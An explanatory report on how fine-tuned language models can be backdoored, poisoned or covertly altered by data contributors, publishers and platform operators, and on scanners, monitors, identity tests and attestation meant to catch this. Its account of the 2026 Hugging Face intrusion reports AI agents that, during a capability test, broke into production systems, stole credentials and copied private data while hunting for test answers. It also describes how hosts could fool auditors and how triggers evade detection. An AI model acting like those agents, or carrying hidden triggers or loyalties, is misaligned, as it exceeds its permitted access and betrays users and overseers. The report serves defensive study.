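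Safe formats such as safetensors store weights as plain data, so reading them doesn't run a program. A safe format would not have stopped the fake Llama model, because its malicious code was in separate files, so users also have to refuse to run code bundled with a model. A safe format doesn't make a chat template trustworthy either, but the user can read the template or replace it with the original developer's.

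Making a model's output more random can improve behavioural tests. With randomness set very high, the *SilentCall* models issued the hidden command on 2% to 4% of requests that lacked the trigger. Clean models never issued it in 12,000 attempts. However, the researchers knew which command to look for, and a real defender would need another way to recognize it.

### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft built a scanner that searches models for unknown triggers. Poisoned models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them, so the scanner gives a model only the opening marker of a user's message and records what the model writes next under 510 different settings. It then collects the fragments that recur most often.

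Next, the scanner scores each fragment by how the model reacts to it. When the prompt contains a real trigger, the model's answers usually become less varied and differ from its normal ones. The model also processes the trigger largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner adds the ten best-scoring fragments to ordinary requests and checks whether any change the model's behaviour. An approximate match can be enough, because many backdoors also respond to part of their trigger.

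The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 21%. Even a rate of 1% would produce about 33,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face.

The scanner also needs some knowledge of the harmful behaviour, despite the claim that it needs none. Its last step used one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so a defender would need a suitable test for each other kind of behaviour. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

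Triggers based on a topic or meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one was related to the trigger. This tested the idea that poisoned models leak their triggers, not the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew the behavior the trigger would cause. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

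### Inspecting the weights

An adapter in a separate file is easier to examine and remove than a change spread through a full model. A user with a trusted copy of the base model can also measure what the publisher changed.

Measuring a change doesn't always show whether it is harmful. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* labelled four of five tampered models as backdoored, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. A user therefore can't tell from the label "suspicious" whether a model has been tampered with.

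*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but an attacker who prepares for the method can make it give misleading results. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) ranked the trigger highly in three of five backdoored models, but also in comparison models trained on the same prompts without learning the backdoor. A high rank therefore shows only that fine-tuning taught the model to recognize a word, which in an insurance model without a backdoor could easily be an airline's name.

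In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find a poisoned model by reading its weights as plain text, without running code. They gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of models or adapters and asked it to pick the poisoned one, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Bad model or adapter | Correct choices by GPT-6 Astra |
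|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by later training | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that always lied or ran a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

Guessing would produce seven or more correct answers out of ten about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence of skill. The result in the last row is no better than chance, and that task is the closest to what an insurer would face. Astra never identified a trigger or correctly described the harmful behaviour. In its ten correct answers on the first task, the traces it mistook for the trigger probably came from the model's gibberish output.

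The two language models in the first tests had only 190 million parameters each, and a real user seldom has a matching clean model for comparison. The agents might have done better with programming tools, which they didn't have. For now, this kind of reading could at most help a defender decide which model to examine further. Introspection adapters can't replace it, because a publisher can alter the weights to defeat them. For some simple classifiers, no feasible inspection can find the backdoor.

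### Limiting what the model can do

A hidden command does no harm until some other software runs it, so the user can check it before it runs. *SilentCall* includes a monitor with two stages. A small classifier first flags commands that look dangerous. A language model then checks the conversation for whether the user's request justifies each flagged command.

On 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. The classifier alone would have flagged 16.35%. At the lower rate, the monitor would still stop about 17 commands a day for an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate ones. It added about half a second per command on average.

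All the malicious commands in that test were the same upload, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other attacks. Strict permissions can stop an attack without recognizing it. The insurer's assistant needs to look up policies and record claims, but not to send files to outside addresses. If the insurer blocks such transfers, the upload fails regardless of what the trigger was or how well the publisher hid it.

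## Attackers who operate the platform

A platform operator controls the model for as long as the travel insurer uses the service, whereas a publisher loses control once the insurer has downloaded the model. The operator can change what policyholders receive from one request to the next, and might do so to save money on computing, to learn from a customer's data or to promote its own views. An employee could do the same without the operator's knowledge.

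### Who has which power

Up to four companies can operate parts of the platform. The base-model developer trains the original model, and the training host runs the fine-tuning. The inference host runs the finished model to answer requests. The model repository, such as Hugging Face, stores files for others to download.

| Power | Base-model developer | Training host | Inference host | Model repository |
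|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the training file | Only if it built the model to leak | Yes | No | If the customer stores it there |
| Read end users' questions | No | No | Yes | No |
| Alter the training | Chooses the starting weights | Yes | No | Can replace the starting weights |
| Change hidden instructions | Can put defaults in the published files | No | Yes | Can edit the published files |
| Supply a different model | Before release | When it hands over the weights | At every request | At every download |

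When the insurer tunes an OpenAI model through Microsoft, OpenAI is the developer and Microsoft fills both host roles. When it tunes a Gemini model on Google Cloud, Google fills all three roles.

The inference host can treat one customer, or one policyholder, differently from everyone else without leaving an altered file for anyone to examine. The developer usually sees none of the insurer's data, but a flaw it plants reaches everyone who builds on the model. An outsider who breaks into any of these companies gains some or all of its powers, depending on which systems they reach.

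### The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The company reported the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried it out during an internal test of their hacking ability. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test.

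According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 production workers, which process datasets for the site, and gained full control of at least one production server. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. They also downloaded four private code repositories and copied data from private datasets.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. The agents modified one private code repository and proposed the change, but OpenAI says the proposal was closed without reaching the live service. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test. The summary, quoted in Schneier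 on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), adds that the only customer records they read were operational data about search queries.

These findings come mainly from the two companies involved, although both brought in outside specialists. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI confirms that agents used exposed account credentials in May, but has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

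The agents were looking for test answers and had no reason to replace anyone's model, so the incident doesn't show whether an intruder could have replaced one. A user who recorded a model's hash before the intrusion can check whether it was replaced without relying on either company.

### Stealing a customer's data

In an ordinary service, the training host can read the training file and the inference host can read every question. Encryption in transit keeps eavesdroppers out, but the server has to decrypt the text before the model can use it. For the insurer, that text includes policyholders' medical details.

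The base-model developer normally sees neither the file nor the questions, but it could build a model that leaks them. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr altered small image and text models so that later fine-tuning stored individual training examples in the weights. Someone who obtained the tuned weights could reconstruct those examples.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that requires no access to the tuned model beyond sending it questions. Zhexin Zhang and colleagues trained base models to repeat material from later fine-tuning when given a particular instruction. At best, they recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 questions in a customer's training file word for word under realistic conditions, and 94.9% under more favourable ones.

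The insurer could therefore tune a model on its own machines and still lose data to the developer, if anyone can chat with the finished assistant. Removing names, policy numbers and medical details from the training file is a better defence against this attack, because the model can't repeat details it wasn't trained on.

### Hidden instructions and secret loyalties

An inference host can change a model's behaviour by editing the system prompt, without training the model. In May 2025, Grok, the assistant that xAI runs on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization and bypassed its review process. It promised to publish the prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

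Users noticed the change because it affected conversations on all sorts of subjects. They would have been much slower to notice an instruction to recommend one repair firm to policyholders with a broken camera. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders criticize them, but it doesn't prove that the company uses the published version.

A secret loyalty is harder to find because it can be in the weights. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a person or organization while appearing to serve its user. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that the head of an AI company could build such loyalties into models that governments and armed forces later adopt. They add that a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on to successors it helps develop. They are describing what more capable systems would make possible, not something that has happened.

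The experimental evidence comes from much smaller cases, such as the *AuditBench* models with a covert preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Agents auditing these models often failed to find the hidden behaviour, even though they were questioning the right model. A dishonest inference host could give auditors a clean model and customers one with a hidden loyalty, so auditors also need evidence of which weights the host runs for its customers.

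### Testing which model an endpoint serves

An inference host can cut its costs by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed model equality testing, a statistical test for this. They collect answers from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then count how often pairs of answers have the same token in the same position. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, two answers from different sources should match about as often as two from the same source. They found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave a different distribution of answers than Meta's published weights did. Compression or a change in software can also cause a difference, so a difference does not prove fraud.

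Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that this test fails when the host cheats only some of the time. They mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from compressed versions. When the compressed versions supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the host only about as often as it would flag an honest one.

Simpler checks did no better at catching compression. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.17% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.84%. Asking a model about its own size or compression produced reliable answers less than 5% of the time. Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, but many services reveal few of these or none. The probabilities also vary slightly with the hardware and software.

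Later tests try to catch hosts that cheat only some of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so a host can't easily detect the audit and use the promised model only for those prompts. For each prompt, the auditor ranks the endpoint's answer among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the endpoint is running the same model, every rank should be equally likely.

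#### One test, step by step

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the idea that honest settings shift all of a model's answers together, while occasional substitution produces a few answers that stand out. An audit with their test works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to the endpoint and keeps one answer to each.
2. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and calculates the surprisal of each token in the answers. This is −log p, where p is the probability the trusted copy gives that token.
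3. Each answer gets a score, z = (S − H) / σ. S is the answer's total surprisal, H is the total that the trusted copy would lead the auditor to expect, and σ is the standard deviation. If H is 20, σ is 4 and S is 34, z is 3.5.
4. The endpoint may use an unknown temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. The auditor therefore recalculates the scores at many temperatures and picks the one at which they add up to nearly zero.
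5. The auditor counts the answers that still have z above 3, and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold.

If the scores followed a normal distribution, 200 honest answers would include about 0.3 with z above 3. The thresholds were higher, between 5 and 8, because some honest settings make unusual answers more common. To set them, the researchers ran the advertised model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, simulated 2,000 audits of each, and chose a threshold that would flag no configuration more than 5% of the time.

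They then tested 26 endpoints that they classified as honest. The false-alarm rate was below 1% for 23 of them and 6.9% for the worst. When the researchers left settings that discourage repetition out of the configurations, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits.

To measure detection, they mixed answers from the advertised model with answers from a substitute. These are the detection rates when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and the substitute answered 10% of 200 requests:

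| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an independent host | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller related model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

These are good results for a test that costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. Under the same calibration, the researchers' adaptations of the two earlier tests detected none of the 10% substitutions tried with short answers. But the zero in the table is a serious exception. Even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests, the test caught that version of the previous release only 7% of the time, so an endpoint that passes could still be serving an older model.

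The test also flagged an honest endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. The test may therefore detect some hidden instructions, but a flag doesn't show whether an instruction or a different model caused it.

#### What identity tests can't cover

A host that wants to harm particular people can alter answers rarely, which is harder to detect than the frequent substitution needed to save money. If it alters one answer in 1,000 at random, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including an altered answer, and *API-TAIL* needs at least six unusual answers. If the host alters answers only for one policyholder, the insurer's own test requests will never return an altered one. Mei and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that a dishonest service can imitate another model's fingerprint.

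The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the advertised model, so the test doesn't work for closed models. An insurer that tuned its assistant in a closed service can instead save answers from the day it accepted the model and compare later answers with them. This could reveal a later change, but not a substitution that the host made before the insurer saved its first answers.

### Why open models are hard to verify

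Another possible answer is to replace closed services with models whose developers publish everything. Supporters of openness compare such models to open-source software, where anyone can read the code and many reviewers have a good chance of finding a flaw. Zingg and colleagues argue that the comparison fails even when a model's weights, data and training code are all published.

To verify an open-source program, a user can review the code, build the program from it and check that the result matches the distributed version bit for bit. The user then knows that the reviewed code produced the program. None of these steps transfers well to a language model:

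- **Review.** A user can read the training code, but the data are too vast to inspect thoroughly, and a few poisoned documents may be enough for a backdoor.
- **Rebuilding.** Very few organizations can afford to train a large model again.
- **Comparison.** A second run would almost certainly produce different weights, even with the same data and code.

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by reading its weights. Some fully open models also depend on closed ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, for example, learned mathematics and programming largely from answers that other language models wrote. A user who checked every published file would still know little about those models.

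Supporters can reply that openness deters cheating even if nobody can rule it out, because a dishonest developer has to hide the evidence in files that anyone can study. Zingg and colleagues agree that this constrains a dishonest developer, but question how much it deters one when the chance of detection is low. They also worry that openness gives users a false sense of security. Published data also remain available when better tools arrive, an advantage that the supporters' reply understates. A backdoor that nobody can find in 2026 may be easy to find in 2030 if the data are public, but a closed developer may keep no public record to search.

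Zingg and colleagues accept that openness has other benefits. Users can search the training data for questions from public benchmarks, whose presence would make a model's scores misleading. Anyone can check attested training by comparing the signed hashes with the published files. Nobody can withdraw an open model that people already hold, whereas Anthropic's closed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were temporarily withdrawn when the US government imposed export controls.

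The argument refutes the claim that publishing everything removes the need to trust the developer. It is much weaker when the suspected attacker is the inference host, because users who run published weights on their own machines know which weights they are using and can test those same weights.

### Self-hosting

If the insurer hosts its own training and inference, no outsider can read its data on the way through the model, edit the system prompt or swap the model for a cheaper one without first breaking into the insurer's systems. Hugging Face self-hosted a model for its own investigation after commercial providers' safeguards blocked its requests to analyse the attack. It ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving.

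The insurer still depends on the developer and the repository, so it has to check and test the model like any other download. Self-hosting also requires suitable hardware and people who can secure it. A small company with poor security might be safer with a large cloud provider than with its own server. If the insurer rents the server, the cloud company may be able to read or change what runs on it.

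### Confidential computing and attested serving

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use someone else's machine without giving the owner access to the data. The model runs in a protected area of memory that the machine's other software can't read or alter. Attested serving adds a signed report of hashes, as attested training does. If the report covers the weights as well as the code, the insurer can check that the weights are the ones it tested.

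Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one graphics processor. Output fell by about 3% when the machine handled 64 requests at once, and by 15% when it handled one at a time. They consider the protection the most robust of the methods they studied, although few customers can use it unless their providers offer it.

Whether the report means anything depends on four details:

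- **The expected hashes.** The insurer needs to know the correct hashes in advance, from a source other than the host.
- **The software.** Someone the insurer trusts has to review the code, because a valid report can describe a program that copies every question to the host.
- **The system prompt.** If the prompt is outside the measured files, the host can change it without affecting the report.
- **The connection.** The insurer's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected area. Otherwise the host could show the insurer a report from one machine and answer from another.

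Like attested training, attested serving also depends on the security of the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys and forge attestation reports. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. This is a bigger problem here than in most uses of the technology, because the suspected attacker owns the building and the servers. Attested serving is therefore a stronger defence against a remote intruder or an ordinary employee than against a determined operator.

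Even a sound report establishes only which files ran, so a model with a secret loyalty will pass if it is the same model that the insurer approved.

### Contracts and outside audits

A contract can prohibit the host from keeping the insurer's data and require the host to name the exact model version and disclose any compression or added instructions. These disclosures would make identity tests more useful. Mei and colleagues had to allow for up to 19 configurations because hosts seldom document their settings, and allowing for so many can hide real substitutions. If the host put the true settings in writing, the insurer could compare the endpoint with one known configuration and treat an unexplained difference as a possible breach.

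A contract deters a company that has money and a reputation to lose, but it doesn't restrain an intruder. It also helps little if the insurer can't detect a breach, so the contract should give the insurer a right to an outside audit.

An auditor with access to the host's systems can examine what a customer can't, including the routing rules, the history of changes to the system prompt and the records of who read which data. In the Grok case, a change log would have been more useful than any statistical test, as long as the person who changed the prompt couldn't also edit the log. The auditor should choose the dates and systems to examine, since a host that sets the scope can leave out the period that matters. An annual visit would miss a prompt change that lasted an afternoon, unless the host keeps records that its own staff can't alter.

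## Choosing defences when several parties are involved

The travel insurer has to consider its contractor, the publisher of its base model and the company that hosts its assistant, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about the others. The table rates ten defences against each position:

- **Useful:** the defence blocks or exposes a main route of attack.
- **Partly:** it catches some attacks or makes them more expensive.
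- **No effect:** the attacker can carry on as before.

The ratings are judgements based on test results, and they assume that an honest party runs the defence. The trainer here is a firm that trains a model for someone else.

| Defence | Data contributor | Fine-tuning customer | Trainer | Weight holder | Weight publisher | Platform operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance and contribution limits | Useful: caps his examples and makes them removable | No effect: he supplies the whole file | No effect: can attack through the code | No effect: uses his own data | No effect: keeps its own records | No effect: can act after training |
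| Dataset screening | Partly: catches visible poison | Partly: misses encoded and harmless-looking data | No effect: the file can be clean | No effect: nobody else sees his data | No effect: needn't show its data | No effect: can change the file later |
| Provider-imposed training objective | Partly: weakens openly harmful examples | Partly: fails on harmless-looking data | No effect: sets the objective itself | No effect: can train again without it | No effect: sets its own objective | No effect: can ignore it |
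| Model audit | Partly: often misses triggers | Partly: caught 56% of test attacks | Partly: finds crude backdoors | No effect: nobody audits a private copy | Partly: publisher can prepare for it | No effect: can show auditors another model |
| Output monitoring with suspension | Partly: stops bad commands, not bad advice | Useful: provider sees requests and can end access | Partly: stops bad commands, not bad advice | No effect: can switch it off | Partly: stops bad commands, not bad advice | Partly: customer can check commands itself |
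| Tamper resistance | Partly: resists a few harmful examples | Partly: works if the provider caps training | No effect: doesn't prevent backdoors | Partly: adds a little work | No effect: can start from other weights | No effect: can serve another model |
| Filtered pretraining data | No effect: poison needs no missing facts | Partly: he must supply the missing subject | No effect: backdoors need no missing facts | Partly: he must supply the missing subject | No effect: backdoors need no missing facts | No effect: can serve another model |
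| Signatures | Partly: hashes expose later edits | No effect: the file is the one he ordered | No effect: can sign a bad model | No effect: he needs no signature | Partly: exposes impostors only | Partly: exposes swapped downloads |
| Attested training | No effect: approved data may hold poison | No effect: the run is the one he ordered | Useful: ties weights to approved code and data | No effect: can train elsewhere | Partly: only if the publisher takes part | Partly: covers the training host |
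| Attested serving with identity tests | No effect: the approved model is the poisoned one | No effect: he gets the model he made | No effect: the backdoor is in the approved weights | No effect: runs the model himself | No effect: the backdoor is in the approved weights | Useful: exposes many swaps |

Only four of the 60 ratings are "useful". No position has more than one, and weight holders and weight publishers have none. Anyone who claims that a product secures fine-tuning should therefore say which position the claim is about.

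No single column describes a customer who writes his own training procedure on a hosted service. Once he exports his adapter for a public base model, he has all the weights and becomes a weight holder.

The table leaves out limits on what a model may do, because they work much the same way regardless of who planted the bad behaviour. These limits don't restrain a customer or weight holder who wants the harmful output.

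### Who runs the defence, and when

A defence can work only if someone the attacker does not control runs it after the attacker's last change. Most of the "no effect" ratings follow from this rule.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks and controls, suggests in *Development-time threats* distorting untrusted training data, for instance by adding noise, so that the model doesn't learn to recognize a trigger. It warns that this doesn't work against an attacker who can edit the data after the distortion. In that case, it recommends training in a separate, trusted environment and applying the distortion there.

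The same problem can invalidate an audit. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020, last updated July 2026), a US non-profit's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2023 study of private container registries, which store packaged software. Researchers at Trend Micro found more than 8,000 registries exposed on the internet, about 70% of which let outsiders change their contents. The packages contained over 1,000 different AI models. Anyone with write access could have replaced a model after its owner had tested it.

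Tamper resistance and filtered pretraining data seem to break the rule, because the developer applies both before a weight holder does anything. They can work only if they are hard to undo. There is some evidence that filtering is, since 10,000 steps of further training did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the models that O'Brien's team tested. There is much less evidence for tamper-resistant refusals. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Step to the Side* that defences against malicious fine-tuning fail against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the attack around it.

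### Whether the attacker has an easier route

Blocking one route matters little if the same attacker has an easier one. If his routes cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ and all serve him equally well, he pays

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Suppose the forger can break a closed model through a fine-tuning service for $300 (an invented figure), or remove the safeguards of an equally capable open model for $1,200, the price Vonk gives for GLM-5.3. If the provider improves its checks until breaking the closed model costs $10,000, the forger switches to the open model. The improved checks add $9,700 to the cost of breaking the closed model, but the forger pays only $900 more.

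The provider's checks are more useful when no open model is good enough for the attacker's purpose. On security tasks, open models have recently trailed the best closed models by about four to seven months. The checks can also stop people who lack the skill or patience to switch to an open model, and they may reduce the provider's legal liability.

An attacker who needs to change a particular victim's model cannot use an open model instead. The insurer's contractor wants policyholders to hear about his repair firm, so he has to influence the assistant they use. His easier route may be prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model reads while working, such as a repair estimate that a policyholder uploads. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that prompt injection is again first in OWASP's ranking of risks to language-model applications, while data and model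 poisoning is fifth. If the assistant obeys instructions in uploaded documents, strict limits on the contractor's training examples will do little to stop him.

### An invented case: a hospital's referral letters

The hospital in this example and its figures are invented. It receives referral letters from 100 clinics and wants a model to mark each letter "urgent" or "routine" so nurses can read the urgent ones first. It downloads an open model and a community adapter trained on medical abbreviations, which raises accuracy from 84% to 91%. It also takes 12,000 old letters, 120 from each clinic, and pays a firm to label them. A rented service runs the fine-tuning, and the hospital runs the finished model on its own server.

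| Party | Position | What it controls | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | Data contributors | The text of their letters | The labels |
| Labelling firm | Data contributor | The labels | The text |
| Base model's developer and adapter's author | Weight publishers | The weights they publish | The letters, the labels and the later training |
| Training service | Platform operator | The training run and the weights it returns | The hospital's server |
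| Hospital | Trainer, and platform operator for serving | The settings, the code and the server | How others made the downloaded weights |

The hospital chooses its defences in order of cost:

1. **Limit the model's role.** The model can write only "urgent" or "routine" and has no tools. Nurses read every letter within two working days, whatever its mark. This costs almost nothing, and a hidden behaviour can then delay a letter but can't leak it or cancel an appointment.
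2. **Check the downloads.** The hospital compares the base model's hash with the one on the developer's own site, refuses to run bundled code and records the adapter's hash. This takes about an hour.
3. **Divide control of the training records.** The hospital deletes the names of patients, doctors and clinics, both from the old letters and from new ones before the model reads them. OWASP recommends deleting fields as a way to make poisoned examples harder to memorize. The hospital keeps its own copy of the text and accepts only labels from the firm. It also assigns the letters at random to the firm's 30 labellers, so each gets about four from any one clinic. A labeller who wants to favour a clinic can mislabel those four, but his colleagues will label the other 116 correctly. The programming takes a day or two.
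4. **Check the labels.** Nurses relabel 600 letters chosen at random, which takes 20 hours at two minutes each. They disagree with honest labels 5% of the time, so a few false labels would be lost among about 30 ordinary disagreements. The hospital therefore counts disagreements by clinic and investigates any clinic with two or more.
5. **Train a second model.** The hospital fine-tunes the same base model without the adapter, at a different service. Both models mark each new letter, and nurses read the letter early if either marks it urgent. This provides a check on both the adapter's author and the first training service, because neither had any part in the second model. With accuracies of 91% and 84%, the models will disagree on 7% to 25% of letters.

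Attested training would come next, but the hospital decides not to pay for it because the second model already provides some check on the training service and nurses already read every letter. It doesn't consider tamper resistance, since nobody in this case gains by removing the model's refusals.

The main remaining risk is the base model. Both fine-tuned models start from it, so a trigger planted there could make both mark an urgent letter as routine, and the patient could wait two extra working days. Using a different base for the second model would reduce this risk. The hospital should also keep real emergencies out of this queue.

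### What changes when two parties collude

A clinic that wants its routine patients seen sooner could bribe the labelling firm's managers to mark its routine letters urgent. About 100 of the clinic's 120 letters are routine, and a model trained on similar letters with conflicting labels will tend to follow the majority. The firm would therefore have to mislabel more than half of the routine letters, say 60. The nurses' sample would include about three of these, and the nurses would have about an 83% chance of finding at least two disagreements for this clinic.

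The firm needs far fewer false labels if the clinic also writes letters for the attack. Before the hospital collects its data, the clinic puts an unusual but harmless phrase in 20 letters, and the firm marks all 20 urgent. No correctly labelled letter contains the phrase, so nothing in the file contradicts the false labels. Twenty may be enough, since one study of fine-tuning produced reliable backdoors with 15 to 23 examples. With only 20 false labels, the chance of at least two disagreements falls to about 36%. Once the model is in use, the clinic can put the phrase in every letter.

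Dividing control of the records has failed, because the clinic and the firm together control both the text and the label. The second model doesn't help either, because it learned from the same labels. Assigning letters to labellers at random still works if the clinic has bribed only one labeller, who would get fewer than one of the 20 letters on average.

The clinic could instead collude with the adapter's author. The author trains the adapter to treat the phrase as a sign of urgency, and the clinic starts using the phrase after launch. The training letters don't contain the phrase and their labels are correct, so the nurses' check won't find anything wrong. The second model lacks the adapter and will often disagree with the adapted model about the clinic's letters. But under the hospital's rule, nurses then read those letters early, which is what the clinic wanted. The hospital therefore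 also has to count these disagreements by clinic.

| Defence | Firm bribed to mislabel | Firm and clinic plant a phrase | Adapter's author and clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses relabel 600 letters | About an 83% chance of a warning | About 36% | About 4%, the same as for an honest clinic |
| Second model without the adapter | Fails: learned the same labels | Fails: learned the same labels | Works if the hospital counts disagreements by clinic |
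| Nurses read every letter within two days | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

A threat model should treat colluding parties as one attacker who can make any change that any of them could make, and can act as late as the last of them. It should also list, for each defence, the parties that must be honest for it to work. For example, the hospital's second training run provides no check on the first service if both companies rent the same machines from one dishonest operator.

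### Whether the published control lists separate these attackers

OWASP, NIST and MITRE publish lists of controls that an organization can start from. OWASP groups its development-time controls by threat, and NIST's taxonomy describes what an attacker can control. Neither has a separate entry for each of the six positions.

| Position | OWASP's development-time threats | NIST's capabilities for generative AI |
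|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Data poisoning | Training data control |
| Fine-tuning customer | No direct match | Model control |
| Trainer | Supply-chain poisoning for a hired firm; development-environment poisoning for an insider | No separate entry |
| Weight holder | Model leak, if he stole the weights | Model control |
| Weight publisher | Supply-chain poisoning | Model control |
| Platform operator | Supply-chain management, which includes model hosting | Left to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies |

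OWASP comes closest to saying who must run each defence. It notes that the recipient of a finished model can't protect the weights while the supplier is making them, and it separates the controls left to the recipient from those the supplier must apply. But it groups hired trainers with strangers who publish models. A customer can require a hired firm to use approved code and attested hardware, but usually can't require this of a stranger.

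OWASP suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are only a few. This can dilute a general preference, but it is a poor defence against a trigger, and Clarke's team found that it can help a backdoor form.

NIST defines model control as the ability to modify a model's parameters, and gives public fine-tuning services and openly accessible weights as examples. This definition groups customers of a fine-tuning service with people who hold the weights, although a provider can suspend only the customers. NIST lists control of the source code as a capability for attacks on predictive AI, such as classifiers, but not for attacks on generative AI, so it has no separate category for someone who tampers with a language model's training code. NIST also advises treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage their outputs can do, which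 supports the hospital's first choice.

MITRE labels each control with the stages at which it applies and a category such as policy or technical, but has no field for the attacker's position. Some descriptions do cover it. For example, MITRE warns that limiting the number of requests may not help against an attacker working on an offline copy of the model. In an entry on red-teaming, added in July 2026, MITRE asks the team to write down the adversary's objectives, access, knowledge and constraints before it starts. A team that does this can then note who would run each of MITRE's other controls and what the attacker could still change afterwards.

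## Testing whether a defence stops the attacker it names

Suppose a company offers a fine-tuning provider a defence that it says stops 95% of malicious fine-tuning. The figure could be accurate for the attacks the company tried and still be a poor guide to what the provider's customers will do. To judge such a claim, take these steps:

1. **Restate the position.** Write down what the attacker can change, in whose copy of the model, and which checks come afterwards. The introspection adapter's 57.8%, for example, applied to a customer who supplies data, not to a publisher who can alter weights.
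2. **Give the tester everything that position allows.** A tester who plays a customer needs an account and a free choice of training file. A tester who plays a weight holder needs the weights and permission to change them by any method.
3. **Let the tester adapt.** The tester should have a full description of the defence and time to design an attack around it.
4. **Vary the data, settings and random seeds.** Report the attacker's best result as well as the average.
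5. **Set a budget in money, examples and computing.** Otherwise nobody can say what "stops" means.
6. **Measure ability as well as harm.** Do this before and after the attack, because either the defence or the attack can ruin the model.
7. **Report false alarms.** For a screening tool, these are the honest jobs it blocks. For a defence trained into the model, they are the harmless requests the model refuses. If a tool raises no false alarms in n independent honest cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

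### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers learned through failures why the third step matters. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Attackers usually find such a change by following the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the loss. By 2018, many published defences seemed to withstand attacks that used this method.

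*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. Small changes to an image could still fool the model, but the usual gradient-based search could no longer find them. Attacks tailored to this effect reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the defences and to 55% for the seventh. The attacks stayed within the limits set in each defence's own paper.

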